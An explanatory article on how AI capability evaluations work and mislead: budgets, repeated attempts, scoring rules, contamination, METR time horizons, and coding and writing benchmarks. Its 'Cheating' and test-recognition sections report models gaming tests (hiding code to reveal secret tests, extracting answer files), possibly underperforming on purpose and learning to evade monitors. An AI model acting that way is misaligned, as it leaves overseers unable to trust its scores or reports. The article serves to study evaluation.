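ARC Prize's testing policy leaves tools such as code execution off by default and prohibits web search, which could leak the hidden games. In a separate experiment, Astra could run its own code, and for one maze game it wrote a route-finder, added rules for combat and modelled the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. This approach is reasonable for a puzzle test, but a programming test without the command line would not measure what employers want to know. Attempts tend to fail at the same step when a necessary tool is missing, and the record may show a correct answer with no work leading up to it if a tool gives too much away.

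It makes sense to test at the highest reasoning effort to find out what a model can do at all, or at the setting people use to find out what they will get. Testing several effort levels also shows whether the model has reached its limit. With the Standard harness, Astra's score was still rising between "xhigh" and "max", so 62.7% may not be the most it could reach there. With the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference to its score.

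A budget can cap actions, tokens, time or money. ARC Prize stops an attempt once the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Under its scoring rule, finishing with that many actions would earn only 4% of the credit for the level, so the cut-off lowers a model's score very little. In a test that scored only whether the model finishes, the same limit could turn a slow success into a failure. METR checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens. If many runs hit the limit while still making progress, the budget was probably too small.

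A very large budget can make a model look better in a comparison with people. Astra's run at "max" in the Standard harness cost about $475 per game, and its best run in the Provider Adapter cost about $342. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. A reader should check what a test cost as well as its stated limit, because ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000 but all twelve Astra runs cost more.

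### The number of attempts

If a system succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, but its chance of succeeding in all k is only p^k. With p = 0.3 and k = 10, it has a 97% chance of solving the task at least once and about a six-in-a-million chance of solving it all ten times, yet either result could be called success. The appropriate measure depends on whether someone can recognise the good attempt and whether the failed ones do any harm.

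A tester has to estimate p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Ten attempts is a typical sample size for a long simulated attack on a computer network. If three succeed, the estimate is 30%, and the 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion in a small sample, runs from 11% to 60%. If six succeed, the interval runs from 31% to 83%.

Samples this small can show that a system is able to succeed and that its success probably wasn't a fluke, but they can't show how reliably it succeeds, and they are poor at ranking systems. If two equally good systems made ten attempts each and had nine successes between them, a split of six to three or wider would happen by chance about 37% of the time. A tester needs roughly 40 attempts with each system to have an 80% chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one.

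Repeating a task doesn't show how a system does on other tasks. METR runs each of its tasks six times, but the resulting 1,000 or so runs are not independent pieces of evidence. On tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The choice of tasks can therefore matter more than the number of runs. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon from about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20.

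Repetition can also inflate a score if a company reports only its best run. OpenAI told Fortune, according to TNW, that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. If the random variation has a standard deviation of two points, the best of five runs will average 2.3 points above the true score. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running an evaluation under different conditions until the score improves. ARC Prize uses a single run, which avoids this selection but leaves the random variation. The difference between Astra's 98.6% at "max" and 99.9% at "high" is therefore weak evidence that one setting is better than the other.

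### The scoring rule

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index that combines nine benchmarks with quite different scoring rules. Some measure the share of tasks a model solves on a single attempt (pass@1). One gives credit for an answer only if it meets every criterion on a list. Another gives no credit for a task when the model breaks a safety rule, even if it achieves the objective.

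These rules can score the same work very differently. If a report has to meet 20 independent criteria and a model meets each one 95% of the time, the model's average mark with partial credit is 95%, but only 36% of its reports meet all 20. Partial credit is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model is improving. The all-or-nothing rule is better for someone who would have to send back a report with one wrong figure. A rule that is too lenient gives high marks to work that a customer would reject, and one that is too strict gives good and bad systems similar scores near zero. A rule based on which of two answers a judge prefers can rank systems but can't show whether any of them is good enough.

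Some work has no automatic check. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements to include more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Expert judgment is slower and less consistent than an automatic test, but an automatic test might have passed a design that ran correctly and measured nothing of interest.

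### The human comparison

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of its games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it on first contact. This doesn't mean that a typical person completes them all. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The action baseline for each level comes only from people who finished that level, so it reflects the typical successful player, a higher standard than the typical player. Astra, at "max" in the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels.

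METR compares models with people using the time people take to do each task. It pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. These people know as little about the project as a new hire does, so METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in a familiar job. Ignoring failed attempts, however, makes the times shorter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for them raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, while the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This is one person's reanalysis, but it suggests that the trend is more reliable than the horizon in hours for any particular model.

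Good comparisons are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks off to do it.

### Tasks seen in training

Even a carefully designed test can give a misleading score if the model was trained on its questions, because the model may recall the answers. This problem is called contamination. Keeping the tasks private prevents simple recall, but a developer can still have a model generate huge numbers of similar tasks, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful ones. The model then gets better at that kind of task, but not necessarily at anything else.

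The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that models were trained, deliberately or not, on tasks from the two earlier ARC benchmarks. Those benchmarks use grids in which numbers stand for colours. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code. This strongly suggests that the training data contained ARC tasks, though it doesn't show how much they raised the model's score.

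Contamination often shows as a high score on old or public tasks and a lower one on new or private tasks. The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard or the tester knows how their difficulty differs. ARC Prize's documents conflict on this for ARC-AGI-3. The paper from April describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, but the testing policy describes the public games as harder. Sol's scores in the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper's description better, but contamination of the public set could also explain the gap.

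### Faulty tasks

Some benchmark tasks have a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a test that rejects correct solutions. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was once the standard comparison. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, according to Lee, so a score much above 93% would be suspicious, since the model would have to reproduce the mistakes in the key. Frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and differences within that range may be noise. Audits of the widely used SWE-bench have shown that programming benchmarks have the same problem.

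Faults in a test's tasks matter more as models improve. A few broken tasks make little difference when a model solves 20% of the test, but they may account for most of the remaining failures when it solves 90%. The best way to find these faults is to read the failures by hand. It is good to start with tasks that every strong system fails, or where several systems give the same "wrong" answer. The tester should also read some successes, because a fault can also let bad work pass.

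### Cheating

METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same basic harness.

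METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways from the same set of runs, changing only how it treated the cheating.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The estimates are so far apart because the horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does when it has to follow the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without it. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to satisfy the scoring program. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

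METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Its task suite also couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours at the time. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

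How often a model cheats depends partly on the test, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions can change the rate. The rate also varies widely between models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that the probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, said that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. A tester who finds cheating could therefore state the rules more clearly and run the affected tasks again, which is more informative than choosing a row of the table. But this helps only with cheating the tester has detected. METR searches for it with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious runs.

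### Models that recognise a test

Tests often look different from real work. The task is unusually tidy, the files contain only what the task needs, and a password may be somewhere no company would leave it. A model can notice these clues, and METR observed that Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment. Reinforcement learning encourages this, because a model that works out how its environment gives reward can get more of it. Mazeika warns that training may also inadvertently teach models to evade the monitors that look for cheating.

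A model that recognises it is being tested might follow the rules more carefully than usual, look for the scoring program, or deliberately do worse, as AISI found models can when a tester tells them to. If it does difficult work without cheating, it has the ability to do that work, whether or not it believed it was being tested. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have held back.

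This problem is worse for tests of inclination. If a model leaves a planted password alone after writing that the file looks like bait, the tester has learned only how it behaves when it suspects a trap. If the next version misbehaves less, it may have improved, or it may have become better at noticing tests. Either could explain why Claude Mythos 5.2 had better sandbox results than its predecessors, since it also suspected tests more often.

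METR makes a similar point about Sol. It was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI could also detect more serious problems. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it there. METR thinks an ordinary test before release can't settle whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

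## Writing code

Code is easier to test than most work, because a tester can run it and compare what it does with what it should do. Such tests prove less for larger tasks. A tester can list in advance nearly everything a single function has to get right, but a whole program involves thousands of decisions, too many for any list of tests to cover.

### From a function to a reported bug

The smallest coding task commonly used to test models is writing one function from a description. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) introduced OpenAI's HumanEval, a set of 164 such problems in Python. The model gets the function's name and a few lines about what it should return, and the tester runs the resulting code on a set of inputs. For a function that returns the median of a list, these might include an unsorted list, a list of even length and a list with one entry.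 Codex, the OpenAI model in that paper, solved 28.8% of the problems on its first attempt. Leading models scored above 90% in 2024, and the test no longer distinguishes between frontier models.

Fixing a reported bug is harder, because the model must first find the fault in a large program. Jimenez and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench from 2,294 real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. The tester restores a project to its state before the repair, gives the model the user's bug report and lets it edit the files. Tests that failed before the original repair and passed after it check whether the fault is gone. Tests that passed both before and after the repair check whether the model's edit broke anything else. The best model in the 2023 paper, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the problems.

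Many of those problems were unclear or had unfair tests. OpenAI had professional developers check a sample, and in August 2024 it published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that passed the check. GPT-4o scored 33% on it at the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% in November 2025. For about a year and a half, companies put this score first when they released a model for programmers.

In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 of the 500 problems, the ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. For example, a test might call a helper function by the name the original programmer chose, even though the bug report never mentions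 that name. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

These two faults make each other worse. About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are flawed. A model that solved all but those 82 would score 83.6%, so Opus 4.5 was already close to what skill alone could be expected to achieve. A later model could score higher by guessing the hidden details correctly or by remembering the original fix, and the score doesn't show which. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs and reviews benchmarks, rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September.

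The data company Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. It has 1,865 problems from 41 projects, longer than those in SWE-bench Verified, and the best model at its launch, GPT-5, solved 23.3% of them. OpenAI recommended it as a replacement when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified, but later audited it too, and SWE-bench Pro has also lost credibility. It shares much of the older benchmark's design, since each problem's tests were based on one particular repair and many of the projects are public.

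Even a sound test of this kind checks only what the code does. Project maintainers also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the AI solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests, for poor quality or broken conventions. If that share held generally, maintainers would accept about 40% of the solutions from a model that scored 80%. But maintainers also reject some fixes written by people, so the gap between a model and a competent programmer is smaller than 40 points.

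### Fifteen repair attempts on a working program

A company can avoid most of these problems by testing models on its own code. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes how the news site VentureBeat did this with a program of about 8,400 lines that it uses to process survey responses. VentureBeat planted five kinds of fault in the program and gave four models the same five bug reports. Two of the models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, are Chinese and cost much less than the others. Each model had three attempts per report, with at most 70 tool calls (file reads, searches or edits) per attempt. Because the faults were new, the repairs are unlikely to have been in any model's training data.

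| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and symptom in the same place | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Stray spaces left in survey answers | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Valid respondents dropped because of a blank field | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Two unrelated faults at once | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
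| Two faults that hide each other | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total passed | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Total cost | $89 | $29 | $10 | $1 |
| Cost per passed attempt | $8.90 | $3.22 | $2.00 | $0.25 |

The faults were hard to fix when the symptom suggested the wrong cause. For instance, stray spaces in the stored data made the survey's percentages wrong. A careless programmer could have hidden the symptom by changing the percentage formula, leaving the spaces in the data. Where there were two unrelated faults, a model could fix one, see the numbers improve and stop. Only Fable avoided this every time.

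In twelve attempts across all the models, none repaired the two faults that hid each other. The total number of respondents matched the published report, but the data included the wrong people, so comparing the totals would not have revealed a problem. Automatic tests also miss this sort of fault unless they check who is in the data as well as how many people there are.

The difference between ten passes and nine is no evidence that Fable is the better programmer. The 95% Wilson intervals are 42% to 85% for Fable and 36% to 80% for Opus, and they are probably too narrow, because the fifteen attempts cover only five faults. When VentureBeat raised the limit to 100 tool calls, Opus also passed ten, for about $33. The difference in price is clearer. Fable's tokens cost twice as much as Opus's, and Fable used more of them. Playtech notes that VentureBeat used the amounts it was billed, although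 each provider had its own rules for discounting repeated input.

DeepSeek's attempts cost about seven cents each, so one could give every bug to the cheapest model first and pass on whatever it can't repair. That would work for the easy fault. For the harder ones, it depends on noticing when a repair has failed. DeepSeek's failures were easier to notice because it mostly ran out of tool calls. Fable and Opus mostly failed by submitting repairs that looked complete but were wrong, so their users need a better check.

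### A day's feature and a whole program

A request for a new feature leaves much of the design open, whereas a bug report describes something that used to work or ought to. Suppose a manager asks for a button that exports a customer list. The programmer has to decide which columns to include, what to do about customers who have asked the company to delete their data, and who may press the button. A tester can specify these choices in the task, which removes part of the difficulty, or leave them out and risk failing a reasonable design that differs from the expected one.

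FrontierCode 2.0 is one of the benchmarks companies now report instead of SWE-bench. Cognition, which makes a programming agent, produced it, but OpenAI reported the latest results for its own models. With both GPT-6.2 models at maximum reasoning effort, Sol scored within half a percentage point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reviewed a set of graphs that included FrontierCode. In most of them, the best scores of Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were similar to those of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's models cost far less at any given score. He points out that OpenAI selected the comparisons. On this evidence, the leading models perform similarly on hard programming tasks, so price aside, their scores give a buyer little reason to choose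 one over another.

Users' complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra concern how it interprets requests, a part of feature work that benchmarks tend to leave out. thezvi found feedback on the model mostly negative. In his view, it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what users want, often does more than they asked, and is very good at producing what an automated grader will reward. These are his and other people's impressions rather than measurements, but they are consistent with training that rewarded passing tests. They also suggest writing down a feature's limits as well as its purpose before handing it to an agent.

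A whole program can be easier to specify than a feature that takes a day to build, if the program already exists. In MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, a model is given a command-line program that it can run but whose source code it can't see, and must write a new program that behaves identically. Hidden tests compare the two programs' output. In preliminary results from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines with more than 40 commands. Epoch guessed that an engineer without AI would need between two and 17 weeks to do the same. The original is open-source, so the model may have remembered parts of it. The model could also settle any doubt about how the program should behave by running the original, so the result is little evidence of how well it can design something new.

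AI agents have done the same kind of work on Bun, a program that people depend on. Bun runs and packages programs written in JavaScript, the language of most websites, and Anthropic has owned it since December 2025. Porting a program means rewriting it for a new language or platform while keeping its behaviour. The agents ported 535,496 lines of Bun in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. At one line per second, reading them would take more than 13 hours on each of the 11 days, so the engineer could not realistically have checked the port line by line. Confidence in it has to come from tests. A port is easier to test than most projects because the old version's output can be treated as correct. Anthropic's prototype operating system had no original to compare against, and the public evidence shows little more than that it boots.

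The half a million lines in the Bun port are also a poor measure of the achievement, because a port can reuse the original's design, features and years of decisions about edge cases. The agents translated existing software rather than creating something new, but the translation would have taken a team many months, and few companies would have paid for it. This is a real change in what one engineer can attempt.

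### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person. Lines of code don't measure difficulty, and neither does a percentage score on a benchmark that mixes trivial tasks with hard ones. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon using RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering; HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks; and 66 new, shorter tasks. Across all three, the tasks take a person from a couple of seconds to about eight hours.

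METR times professionals on the tasks, then records how often the model succeeds at each one. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to this decline:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the model's probability of success on a task that takes a person time t. The horizon h is the task length at which P is 50%, because the logarithms cancel when t equals h, leaving P = 1/(1 + 1). The slope b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses base-2 logarithms, going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from four hours to eight.

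Claude Opus 4.5 is a good worked example because METR published two points on its curve. The model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The ratio of 289 to 27 is 10.7, which is 3.42 doublings. So b = 1.386/3.42, or about 0.41.

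For an eight-hour task, t is 480 minutes, which is 0.73 doublings beyond the horizon. Multiplying by b gives 0.30, so P = 1/(1 + exp(0.30)), or about 43%. With a slope of 0.41, the odds of failure grow by half each time the task doubles in length.

| Time a person needs | Success rate on Opus 4.5's fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
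| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The curve is shallow, so the model has a fair chance at tasks much longer than its 50% horizon but still fails many that are much shorter. A model with the same 50% horizon and a steeper slope of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 111 minutes instead of 27, but would succeed on only 32% of eight-hour tasks. Anyone comparing models for dependable work should therefore also look at the 80% horizon. The Decoder pointed out that Opus 4.5 was no better than some older models on that measure.

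Taken literally, the same curve puts Opus 4.5's 99% horizon at about seven seconds. This figure reflects the shape of the curve more than the model's ability, because measuring a 1% failure rate takes hundreds of attempts.

### How far to trust the number

METR's estimate of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping, drawing many random samples from its own tasks and refitting the curve to each one. A researcher writing for METR (2026) about the measure's limitations had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Intervals had historically extended about a factor of two in each direction, but they widened as models began to solve most of the tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged the task suite and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured (METR, 2026). The estimate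 for Opus 4.5 rose to 320 minutes, well inside the old interval.

The suite had few tasks near the horizon of the best models. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 in the range that mattered most at the time, so one or two successes could move a horizon a lot. Most of the 14 were machine-learning tasks or security puzzles that involve recovering a hidden piece of text. AI companies train for these skills, and OpenAI has said so openly about its Codex models. The post argues that progress on the chart may not carry over to other work, because the chart measures what the companies are concentrating on anyway. It doesn't accuse anyone of training for the chart itself.

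That seems right as a limit on what the horizon covers, but a model whose maker trained it for machine-learning engineering is still useful for that work. The five-hour figure shouldn't be read as applying to every kind of five-hour job, or even to every kind of programming.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. He used item-response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty did rise steadily over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes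 to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

In the worked example, the standard curve shows Opus 4.5's success rate falling from 95% on two-minute tasks to 79% on 30-minute ones. If all those tasks are about equally hard for models, the true rate barely changes over that range, and it could cross 80% almost anywhere within it. The 80% horizon of 27 minutes is then very sensitive to small changes in the success rate, and a modestly better model could have a horizon several times as long. Fithian reports that his estimates predict results better than the standard ones on data held back from the fitting.

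The human times also contain errors. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This would shift every model's horizon by the same factor, so the doubling time would not change. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would make the trend wrong. For example, if METR gave its long tasks to more skilled people than its short ones, the recorded times would understate how hard the long tasks are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

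### The November 2026 figures

By early 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's task suite to measure well. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2 two months earlier, but the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. As Lee explains, a test can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if it includes tasks the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest. The apparent jump could have been due to faster progress or chance.

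Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update on 20 November, adding tasks that METR thinks would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks with checkable results that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no success rate for the week-long tasks, though METR's headline figures are normally for a 50% success rate.

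| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes (first estimate) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week (press account) |

A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year. The four-month rate that Newsroom America gives for the earlier chart is about eightfold a year, and the seven-month rate in the 2025 paper is a little over threefold. The new rate agrees fairly well with the table, where the rise from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. But the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that much faster and much slower rates would fit too.

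The change of method matters more than the change of rate. As Faisal notes, the human completion times in the new suite are mostly estimates, whereas the original method relied on timing people at work. METR had little choice, because paying professionals to spend weeks on test tasks is expensive. But people often underestimate how long a software project will take, though they may not do so when the project is someone else's. If the estimates were off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for the older times, a task estimated at a 40-hour working week could take anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

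If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a working week, and its success rate falls as gradually with task length as Opus 4.5's, it would succeed on about 72% of eight-hour tasks and 90% of one-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be just under four hours. The 72% figure is a reasonable rough estimate of how often the best systems can build a feature that would take a person a day, provided the specification is complete and a program can check the result. The update found that models were weaker on tasks that call for judgment, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons greatly overstate what models do in real research work.

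### More code is not more software

AI has increased software output much less than coding activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that it raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Programmers may be writing more code for each release without producing much more software that people want.

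*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that didn't. The projects that adopted it sped up a great deal at first, but the gain was temporary. Their code also became more complex and drew more warnings from automatic quality checkers. These increases lasted, and the study links them to the later slowdown. A team can therefore lose the time it saved, because each new change has to fit into code that is harder to understand.

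Releases increased less than code partly because coding is only part of the work. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the changes, test them with users and write the documentation. If coding takes 36% of the time and becomes 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, the whole process becomes only 1.3 times as fast. An increase of 180% in coding and 30% in releases is about what we would expect from a tool that speeds up only coding. We chose 36% to fit these figures, but it isn't an implausible share for professional programmers.

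Downloads are an even less direct measure. People need only so many new programs, so if every developer releases more, the average release will attract fewer users, however good it is. Much of what agents write is also never published. A script that repairs one company's sales report has no public downloads, and a study of releases would leave out VentureBeat's survey program even if an agent had written all of it.

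These replies support the claim that the systems can write code, but not the claim that companies using them get proportionally more software, and the evidence so far is against that second claim. The finding about complexity is also harder to rebut than the one about releases. He and colleagues studied tools from 2025 and earlier, and stronger models may write cleaner code or tidy up code from earlier models. But stronger models also write far more code, and nobody has followed a project like the ported Bun long enough to know how easily people or later agents can maintain half a million lines that no one has read.

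## Writing prose

Prose has no equivalent of a test suite. Software can count the words in a report, check the spelling and confirm that a quotation appears in its source, but it can't tell whether the argument holds or whether anyone would read past the first page. The lack of an automatic check for quality probably slows training, as Karpathy argued. It also makes a model's writing harder to test, because the tester has to rely on readers.

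### Readers disagree, and model graders may be biased

Even professionals judging work in their own field often disagree. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared documents from their own occupations, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. With literary writing, agreement depends heavily on who is reading. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Readers with a Master of Fine Arts, the usual American degree for writers, reached 0.41 when choosing the better written of two excerpts. College-educated general readers reached 0.08, which means two readers would pick the same excerpt about 55% of the time. A large group of such readers can still reveal a shared preference, but one person's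 opinion of one story is very weak evidence of what others will think.

Grading with another model is faster and cheaper. OpenAI trained a grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five points less than the experts agreed with each other. But an agreement rate doesn't show which side the grader's errors favour. Suppose experts prefer the machine's document in 50 of 100 pairs, and the grader disagrees with them on 34 pairs, which is a 66% agreement rate. If the disagreements split evenly, the machine still scores 50%, but if 27 of the 34 favour the machine, it scores 70%.

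A model grader may well favor machine text, because it and the writer have learned from similar data, and because a company may train the writer to produce text that the grader scores highly. A model may also recognize the author of a text after names are removed. When Fable 5.2 identifies an author with at least 25% confidence, it is right 87% of the time, according to thezvi. OpenAI recommends human experts and does not consider its grader a full substitute for them.

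Testers have three better methods. One is a blind comparison, in which readers see two texts without names and choose the better one. Readers don't have to define good writing, but both texts could be unusable. Style can also reveal the author. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

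Expert markers score each text against a list of requirements, so their marks can show whether a document is fit to send. According to IBTimes UK, Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal assignments, gives no credit for work with a material factual error such as an invented citation. However, markers who follow a list find only the faults it covers, so a dull and repetitive memo could get full marks.

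The remaining method is to measure how a text affects its readers, such as whether they change their minds or give money. This avoids having to judge the style, but a text may succeed for reasons unrelated to good writing.

### Professional documents

GDPval compares AI models with human experts at producing the kinds of documents people produce at work. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who built 1,320 tasks from their own work in 44 mostly digital occupations. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product by a human expert. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. For the published scores, each model did 220 of the tasks three times, and three experts compared each result with the human version without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour.

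The early scores below come from the paper and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. The April 2026 scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Model | Score reported | Wins or ties against the human expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
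| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

These scores count ties as well as wins, so a model that tied every comparison would score 100%. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard also has a measure that counts only wins. GPT-5.5's 84.9% is impressive, but it means that its document either beat or tied the professional's about 85% of the time. Small differences near the top are also hard to interpret. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version of the same model, scored slightly lower, at 82.3%.

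Later results are harder to compare. OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) described as odd. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects. Artificial Analysis (2026) maintains its own adaptation of GDPval, on which GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, which is also used in chess, that gap means Sol would win about 56% of comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it put less work into each document.

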